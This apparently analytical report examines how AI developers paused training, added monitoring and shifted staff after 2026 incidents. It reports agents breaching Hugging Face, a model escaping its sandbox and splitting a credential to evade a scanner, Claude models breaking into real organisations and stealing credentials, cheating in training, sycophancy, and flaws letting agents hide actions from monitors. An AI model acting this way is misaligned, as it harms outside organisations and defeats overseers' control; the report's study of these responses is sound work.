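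OpenAI has not said when the hold on its largest run began. If the hold began on 20 July, when the company shut down a system it used for training, it lasted 39 days. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

The figure for Astra's delay comes from a spokesperson, who told Fortune (2026) that everything paused after the breach and that OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe. Astra came out 45 days after 20 July, so these events could have delayed it by at most about six and a half weeks. OpenAI kept selling its existing products during this time, and stressed in an August newsletter that it had not paused all research, training or customer-facing products.

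OpenAI wrote of "great cost" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the delays, the engineers' time and the new monitoring. OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but didn't say how many. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). That is more than six times the top of the experts' range.

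OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for the inference it monitors, not to its total computing power, and the figure varies widely between kinds of work. Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to changing it, and it happens during reinforcement learning and testing as well as when customers use a product.

Even so, monitoring could be the largest item on the list. If, for illustration, a quarter of a lab's research computing power goes to inference that it monitors, monitoring would add 5% to the total, and a lab with a fixed budget would have to do about 4.8% less research. A complete two-week halt would lose 3.8% of a year's research, and OpenAI's pause was far from complete. Monitoring also uses computing power every year, and the amount grows with the amount of inference that the lab monitors.

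### Where the computing power went

Stopping work on one model doesn't necessarily slow a company down. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how the company allocated its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips it uses for training. The shutdown on 20 July sharply reduced computing power for reinforcement learning. Most of the Astra runs over the next two and a half weeks tested the new safeguards.

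The finding of 7 August led to stricter rules for Astra, and in the following week Astra's GPU allocation fell by a further 59.2%. But researchers moved most of those GPUs to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the work that OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

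Moving GPUs to weaker models may still have reduced the danger, since Astra was the model that worried OpenAI. But if the danger depends on how much computing power goes into capability research, as in Gan's model, the move would have achieved very little. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. They had more computing power than before, and more experiments don't always mean faster progress, but this is not what one would expect from a company that had slowed all its work.

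The Next Web concludes in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that "the compute moved rather than stopped". That fairly describes the week after 7 August, but not the last days of July.

### A greater willingness to pay, or a bounded price

This can be read as evidence that visible danger made OpenAI willing to give up more for safety. Monitoring is the strongest example. OpenAI was already monitoring its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in the tests that led to the breach. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. After the breach, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

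OpenAI may have made these sacrifices because it came to think a breach was more likely, rather than because it came to value safety more. Suppose that monitoring a set of tests costs $5 million and would prevent a breach that would cost a company $500 million. If the company puts the chance of a breach at one in 1,000, monitoring is worth only $500,000 to it. If it raises its estimate to one in 20, monitoring is worth $25 million. Its willingness to pay for a given cut in risk is the same in both cases, but it buys the safeguard only in the second. The company might stop paying for monitoring if its estimate fell again after a few quiet years.

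OpenAI also slowed down without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Anthropic's position was that its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's pause is evidence against the view that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. It also fits most of the economic models, because a delay of a few weeks probably reduced OpenAI's chance of winning the race by much less than the 20 percentage points in the two-lab example.

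OpenAI also bore some of the harm. Its agents had read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems, and it faced legal trouble and embarrassment that its competitors mostly escaped. Its response is therefore weaker evidence of how it would treat a danger that all developers shared.

The alternative reading is that OpenAI gave up only a limited amount and went back to its plans. When it slowed work on Astra in August, it said it would eventually release the model, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI never publicly treated cancelling Astra as a possibility. It restarted its large run two days after publishing the technical report, and released Astra six days after that. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

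OpenAI's short delay doesn't necessarily show indifference to safety, because a developer willing to wait much longer might have released Astra on the same day after seeing its test results. OpenAI built a test, based on the breach, of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems while it was supposed to be solving a task. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses for customers, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI designed the tests and decided itself that the results were good enough, when it had a finished product ready to release.

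On balance, the monitoring looks like a lasting increase in what OpenAI will give up for safety, at least while it remembers the breach. The training pauses were real sacrifices but seem more limited, because OpenAI expected a fix and could use much of its computing power elsewhere in the meantime.

### If there had been no victim, no publicity and no finding about Astra

OpenAI would probably have given up some of this even if its agents had damaged only its own systems. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network, and the company began to stop the tests that day, before it knew of any link to Hugging Face. It later said that it ordered the 20 July shutdown because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. But by 20 July it was also finding out about the outside victim, so we can't tell from the timing how much each motive mattered.

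OpenAI's response to another failure gives a rough comparison. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it took responsibility for the breach, describes problems with a model it had trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access to it, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. So OpenAI was willing to interrupt its work even when no other company had been hacked, but it paused the use of only one model. After the breach, it paused reinforcement learning on all its latest models meant for release. The failure was less serious than the breach, which could by itself explain the smaller response.

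Publicity is harder to rule out. Within days of the disclosure, Delangue was asking for details of the hack. By 10 August, American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office (2026). Later that month, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. The subpoena came too late to explain the two-week pause, though OpenAI could have anticipated it.

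OpenAI gave its full account only on 18 August, after the two-week pause had ended, which makes the pause somewhat better evidence of its motives. But OpenAI (2026) had announced on 21 July that it was accepting strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", and the company had promised a technical report, so its leaders must have expected the public to learn what they had done.

The finding about Astra would have led to delays even without the breach, as long as OpenAI followed its own safety rules. Those rules, set out in its Preparedness Framework, define a critical level of cyber capability. A model at this level can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release. The steps OpenAI announced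 on 7 August followed those rules, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach, so the finding was a separate reason for caution. The dates help to separate the effects of the breach from those of the finding. The two-week pause started before 7 August, so the finding can't have caused it. The finding caused the later fall in Astra's GPUs. The breach and the finding probably both contributed to the hold on the largest run and the late release. This division is uncertain, because the people judging Astra's capability had just watched other models break into a company and may have been more willing to call it critical than they would have been in June.

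OpenAI's hold on its largest run can have lasted at most about six weeks. Anthropic accepted a six-week delay in November, which suggests that a developer can accept a delay of that length without a breach of its own. But the industry had by then spent four months discussing the Hugging Face breach, so Anthropic's decision doesn't show what either company would have done if the breach had never happened.

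### The second pause

OpenAI paused work again after a smaller incident. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in training got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, as IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's argument that the training was safe had assumed that models could not reach the live internet, and the incident proved that assumption wrong.

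This pause was broader than the one in July, although it did not follow an agent's breach of another company. That suggests OpenAI had become quicker to stop. The pause was also shorter. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, less than a week after OpenAI announced the pause, this time without internet access for frontier training.

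Publicity may have mattered here too. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed separate incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites over the summer. But the White House was not pressing for a halt. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

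OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. Regular short pauses would be a real change from June, when its staff let a test continue after an alert. But the company might still be willing to give up fairly little. Both pauses ended within weeks, once OpenAI was satisfied with its new safeguards, and neither shows what it would do if a fix took six months and a rival was about to release a better model.

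## Other AI incidents and near misses, 2023–2026, and what developers did next

OpenAI's two pauses were the decisions of one company in one summer. The table compares eight other events from 2023 to 2026.

| Event | What people saw | Who suffered harm | What the developer gave up | For how long | Did rivals change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Threats and declarations of love in long chats | Some users, mildly | Long conversations | Began easing the limit after four days | Google also capped chats in its new chatbot |
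| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Extreme flattery | Some users | The update | Permanently | No clear change |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests that could not rule out help with weapons | Nobody | Computing power and staff time | Still in force, in extended form | OpenAI added similar safeguards in July |
| Grok, July 2025 | Praise for Hitler | People the posts attacked | Text replies on X | Days at most | No clear change |
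| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Nobody known | General sale of its best model | Nine weeks | OpenAI also restricted its cyber-capable models |
| OpenAI's long-running model, disclosed July 2026 | Escape from a test environment | Nobody known | Internal use of one model | Not stated | No clear change |
| Claude's break-ins, disclosed July 2026 | Unauthorised access during tests | Three organisations | Cybersecurity tests and some training | Up to several weeks, longer for some training | Anthropic was itself reacting to OpenAI |
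| Tens of thousands of incidents, reported September 2026 | Attempts to evade safeguards and monitors | Mostly nobody known | OpenAI had just paused training after a related incident | Until 1 October | Anthropic commissioned an outside review |

### Product failures with cheap fixes

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. In long conversations the chatbot threatened some users, and it told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft limited chats to five turns, raised the limit to six after four days, and kept raising it over the following months.

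In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users so heavily that it praised some for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days. It later admitted that some of its testers had felt something was off, but said it had released the update because other test results and feedback from trial users were favourable. It promised to treat such problems as reasons to block future releases. Keeping that promise could require more of OpenAI than the withdrawal did, because the previous version was ready to restore.

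In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI deleted posts, briefly switched off Grok's text replies and removed the instructions it blamed for the remarks. A Turkish court blocked some of the posts, and Poland's government said it would complain to the European Commission. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, a day after the posts, and within a week the company had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million.

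Shortening a chatbot's conversations doesn't require halting a training run, so these responses show only that the companies would make small sacrifices for safety, not how much more they would have given up. The launch of Grok 4 is more informative. Delaying it by a week or two to check the new model for the same fault would have been a small sacrifice, but xAI didn't do it.

### Alarms before any harm

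Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had. Tests had not shown that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, but Anthropic could no longer rule this out. It added filters to block such help and more than 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal.

Anthropic released the safeguards and the model on the same day, so customers saw no delay, but the safeguards required staff time and computing power. Anthropic's researchers had reported in January 2025 that an early version of the filters increased the computing power needed to run a model by about 24%.

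Withholding Claude Mythos was a bigger sacrifice. The model had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone undetected for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In the model's system card, a published report on its testing, Anthropic said it kept the model off general sale because of this jump in capabilities. From 7 April 2026 it offered the model only to organisations that defend important software. Anthropic (2026) listed Google, a direct competitor, among the first. By early June the group had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

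Anthropic still earned some revenue from the restricted version of the model, which had a list price more than twice that of the later public one. It may also have had too few chips to serve everybody, in which case it would have had to ration the model anyway and lost less by restricting it. When it released the public version, Fable 5, on 9 June, Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions for two weeks and then remove it until it had more capacity.

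Anthropic had said in April that before such a release it needed safeguards able to "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs" (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison). By June it considered them ready. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a general method of bypassing the safeguards. Britain's AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic released the model anyway. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. That timing is awkward for Anthropic, but it had said in April that it wanted to release models of this class eventually.

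Fable 5's safeguards passed sensitive requests to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but it sometimes affected harmless questions. The founder of one company told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic revised the safeguards in September, and in October it widened a programme that gives vetted security professionals models with fewer blocks. If the filters have become better at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones, Anthropic can interrupt users less without reducing protection. In that case the safety tax has fallen, and Anthropic's willingness to pay may be the same as before.

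OpenAI has also restricted access to its cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It slowed Astra in August, again in response to measured capability.

Developers held models back long before 2026. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over about nine months in 2019 and delayed GPT-4 by seven months for alignment testing, according to mtslive's *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*. Anthropic kept models like Mythos off general sale for nine weeks, and Astra was late by at most six and a half weeks. Four cases are too few to establish a trend, but they fit the prediction that developers tolerate less delay as AGI gets closer. They don't show that developers give up less money, because OpenAI had no product to sell in early 2019, while nine weeks of sales of the best model in 2026 may have been worth far more than what OpenAI gave up over the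 whole GPT-2 delay.

### Models that got past their limits

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal access to its long-running model after several failures during limited use. In one, staff had told the model to post a result only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. According to OpenAI, the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the result on a public website. In another, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into pieces that the scanner would not recognise.

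OpenAI told the public about the pause several weeks after it had restored access, so the pause is somewhat better evidence of its motives than a public one would be. But OpenAI gave up little, and it chose when and how to disclose the pause.

Anthropic made larger sacrifices, also without announcing them at the time. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began cheating on its tasks. In April it paused all changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks it trains models on) for about a month, and it found problems in more than 10% of them. That month it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Most teams had returned to their usual work by early summer.

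According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company worked to improve its alignment and security because its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, and because Mythos was now worth stealing. Theft would hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, so Anthropic was acting partly to protect itself.

The effort also missed the cybersecurity tests, where the damage was happening. In April a Claude model broke into an outside organisation's systems during one of these tests, and Anthropic didn't notice until July. It began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found six where Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all.

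- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then stole and used.
- A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

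A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, but Claude had been told they weren't. Anthropic therefore saw the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August it had also listed two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By then AISI had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests.

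Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August. According to Axios, Anthropic said on 14 August that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. That statement was compatible with the partial pause, which applied to some kinds of training and not to whole models. But the partial pause had probably begun by then, so anyone relying on the statement would have underestimated what Anthropic was giving up.

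Anthropic has not said how much computing power the paused training had used or whether it moved that power to other work, as OpenAI partly did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down" (*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

### Investigations in Europe

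Regulators can add to the consequences a developer faces after an incident. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed in October that the European Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's breaches. The office had judged the companies' voluntarily published documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

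The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a developer up to 3% of yearly sales under the EU's AI Act, but the Act exempts research, and both companies' breaches happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks.

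A percentage fine grows with a company's sales, unlike the fixed $1 billion fine in the earlier example, but it may still be small compared with what the company stands to gain. Suppose a company sells $50 billion of AI services a year and sees a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine, $1.5 billion. Avoiding that risk is worth $150 million to the company. If a month's delay would lose it $1 billion, the threat of a fine alone would not persuade it to wait.

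The AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, after both companies had stopped their cybersecurity tests. Its fines therefore can't have been an immediate threat in July, although the companies knew the powers were coming and that victims could sue.

### Which events led to large sacrifices

The developers that gave up a lot did so after a test or a real break-in provided evidence that a model could break into computer systems. Harm to outsiders was a poor guide to the size of the response. Grok's posts attacked real people and xAI gave up almost nothing, while Anthropic withheld Mythos without any known victim. Publicity alone doesn't explain the difference either, because Bing's threats and Grok's posts made headlines around the world.

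OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the breach had made them more urgent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This account makes the company look far-sighted, so it deserves some suspicion.

The comparison also doesn't separate several possible causes. Every costly response to measured capability came from OpenAI or Anthropic, both of which had written rules about dangerous capabilities. xAI might have ignored the same test results. Controlling a model's hacking ability also takes more work than correcting how a chatbot talks to users, so a developer that cared equally about both would still spend more on the first.

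Developers have made larger sacrifices for safety since 2023, going from shortening conversations to pausing training and withholding a flagship model. This supports the prediction that visible danger makes developers sacrifice more, because they did so even as the potential rewards grew. But the failures also became more serious. A developer that once accepted a day's delay for a small risk and now accepts a month's delay for a risk 50 times as large may be giving up less time relative to the risk.

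Few of the interruptions lasted more than about two months. Filters, monitoring and tighter security have lasted longer, partly because a developer can make them cheaper with practice. Customers' complaints also seem to affect which measures last. Microsoft relaxed its limit on conversations and Anthropic revised its filters after both had irritated users, but few people would notice a control that makes a model harder to steal. The bargaining experiments suggested that developers would keep the safety measures customers insist on, but in these cases customers mostly wanted fewer restrictions.

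### Incidents that stay hidden

This comparison can include only disclosed incidents, which are far from a complete record. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports, citing sources, that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something that evaluators would consider problematic. The cases included sandbox escapes, hijacked websites and attempts to avoid monitors. Many were not yet public, and most had caused no known harm. Some came from tests in which staff deliberately tried to make the models misbehave.

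Such totals depend heavily on how much a company tests. If two models are equally safe and each misbehaves in 2% of runs, a developer that runs its model a million times will find 20,000 incidents, and one that runs its model 10,000 times will find 200.

Many victims don't know anything happened. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected Claude's break-ins. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A developer's own records may also have gaps. Reuters also reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards.

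Public databases can't fill the gap if they rely on the news. For example, the OECD incident monitor's entry on Claude's break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), draws on a press article.

Selective disclosure could make developers look more willing to make sacrifices for safety than they are. Suppose 100 incidents occur, and companies make a real sacrifice after 20 of them. If they disclose 75% of those cases but only 10% of the others, the public learns of 15 incidents with a sacrifice and eight without. Sacrifices then appear to follow about 65% of incidents rather than 20%. Developers can also look less willing than they are when they don't disclose their sacrifices. Anthropic, for example, did not disclose its spring reassignments until August.

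Mandatory reporting would reduce the problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes requiring developers to report safety incidents promptly in four areas, including cybersecurity and loss of control, and allowing the government to block dangerous releases. Developers would also need to be required to search for incidents. Anthropic found its break-ins by voluntarily searching old records, and it may now face an investigation that a developer that hadn't searched would have avoided.

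## Spending records: staff, computing power and testing time for safety, 2020–2026

We need figures for several years to see whether a developer is giving safety more of its resources as AGI approaches, because its reaction to an incident covers only a few weeks. Most of the public figures come from former employees, journalists or the companies themselves, and few developers count the same things.

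### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years (Shapira, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*). OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over the four years. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research itself, which would take a lot of computing power.

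OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently never got the computing power it was promised. About six people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it received far less than the promised 20%, through an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs. OODA Loop relays a team member's account that OpenAI often refused even a fraction of the promised amount. These sources are anonymous, and the articles may rely on some of the same people. But Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly when he left that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

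OpenAI never explained to the team how it would calculate the 20%. One of Fortune's sources said the 20% could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team very little in its first year and still met its commitment.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power secured by July 2023. For example, a company that had secured 100 units might promise 20 of them to its safety team. If it used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use each year after that, it would use 4,000 units over four years, and the safety team's 20 units would be 0.5% of the total.

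Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months into the four years. OpenAI then dissolved the team and folded its work into broader research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024).

This fits the prediction that developers spend less on safety as the prize gets closer, since ChatGPT's success had given OpenAI many profitable uses for its chips. But the team may also have lost out for political reasons. Sutskever had taken part in the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, which probably hurt the team's requests for more GPUs.

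### Safety staff

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety there were left. OpenAI's total staff grew from about 770 in November 2023 to more than 1,700 in September 2024, according to the New York Times. If all 30 were there in late 2023, AGI safety staff fell from about 4% of the company to about 1%.

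By contrast, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) reported in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that their safety team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by the time of writing in 2024. Together these increases come to 90%.

| Developer | Number of people | Share of all staff | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023–2024 | Fell from about 30 to about 16 | Fell from about 4% to about 1% | One critic's estimate, for a narrow group |
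| Google DeepMind, 2023–2024 | Grew by about 90% | Growth rates don't reveal it | The team's account of itself |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Dozens moved to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow | A "substantial fraction" of all efforts | The company's own account, with no starting number |

In 2024, OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety researchers, while Google DeepMind's AGI safety team almost doubled. The two companies had similar technology and faced similar competition, so rising stakes across the industry can't explain the difference. Leadership and internal disputes probably matter a great deal.

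A fall in safety staff at one company also doesn't mean fewer people work on safety overall. A group of OpenAI employees left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder on Fortune's list of departures, moved to Anthropic in 2024.

Team closures are also a poor measure of safety spending. OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in 2024, and Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* reports that it dissolved a Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months. Intelligibberish is an obscure website, so this report needs better confirmation. The Mission Alignment team had only six members, and a company could close a team that small and still employ more safety staff than before. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI, according to The Information.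 Some of them may have continued similar work there.

The figure for Anthropic comes from the announcement of its delayed pretraining. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that most of the dozens of employees who had already moved to safety and security work came from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and that they were to stay there indefinitely. The group still moving included several senior leaders. The "substantial fraction" is from Amodei's September essay. Without a total, the size of the change is hard to judge. A hundred people would be 2% of a company of 5,000 but 20% of a research department of 500.

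### Time for testing before release

OpenAI reportedly allowed much less time for testing in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4 but that some had less than a week with o3, a model designed to reason at length before answering. The Washington Post had reported in July 2024 that OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date.

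| Model | Release | Reported time for safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | At least 27 days |

These numbers are not strictly comparable. The first three come from people who spoke to reporters, and the figure for o3 applies only to some testers. The 27 days for Astra run from OpenAI's first evidence of critical cyber capability to the release, so they include time spent building safeguards. GPT-4 was also a bigger step up from its predecessor than GPT-4o was, and a smaller update may need less testing.

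*The OpenAI Files*, a dossier that two watchdog groups published in 2025, raised wider concerns about OpenAI's commitment to safety. But it drew partly on media coverage, as Fortune (2025) notes, so it doesn't independently confirm what newspapers had reported.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it could test faster because it had automated more of the work. A later result from Anthropic makes that plausible. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of safety goals it has completed or changed, compares an automated system with people who had competed for rewards by trying to get past the company's biological weapons filters. In all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters, the system did at least as well as the best human entry, and it took one or two days instead of weeks or months.

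So a developer can cut testing time without making the tests worse, at least when it knows which dangers to look for. Unexpected dangers are harder to find quickly. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

A developer may also drop a check because it seems redundant. According to Anthropic's archive, the company started reviewing samples of its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave. The review found nothing that other checks had missed, so Anthropic no longer runs it routinely. That seems like a sensible saving, though the review might have found nothing new because it was bad at detecting problems.

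### Published research and outside grades

The number of safety papers a company publishes is a poor measure of its safety spending. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Each paper adds one to the count, though one might take two people a month and another 30 people a year. A company may also keep findings about weaknesses in its own security private, so its safety spending could rise while it published less.

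In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts grades companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. The table shows the overall grades from three editions and the latest grade for existential safety, which reflects how well a company has prepared to control AI at or above human level.

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
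|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D | D+ | F |
| xAI | D | D | F | F |

The industry's safety ratings barely changed overall in a year when its models became far more capable. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions of the rankings, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI's lower grade may mean very little, since it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3.

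The index measures what companies do and disclose, not what they spend. A company that published its existing safety procedures could get a better grade without hiring anybody. Future of Life Institute (2025) attributed the gap between the best and worst companies partly to limited disclosure. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, so it isn't neutral, although the panel does the grading.

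### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. It had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and better security for the weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Nolan reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

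Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is about half its lead.

The effect on revenue is harder to estimate. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If revenue kept growing at that rate and all of the growth depended on the newest model, a six-week lag would lower revenue by about 16% at any given time, or $2.7 billion in a quarter like the third. The real loss is probably much smaller, because customers also buy more of the existing models and Anthropic may make up some of the lost time. Its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected a large loss.

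The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it appears to. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this, though another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Even if the pause is real, Anthropic can use the chips for something else, as OpenAI did when it slowed Astra.

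Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, gave investors little reason to expect it to slow down. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and took it to mean that Anthropic would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced that it had slowed down by itself. OpenAI's leaders wrote the same day that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model, according to Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (2026). Neither company seems to have waited for a binding agreement.

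Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A safety programme costing $8 billion would be only 1% of that, although it would be enormous by the standards of a few years earlier.

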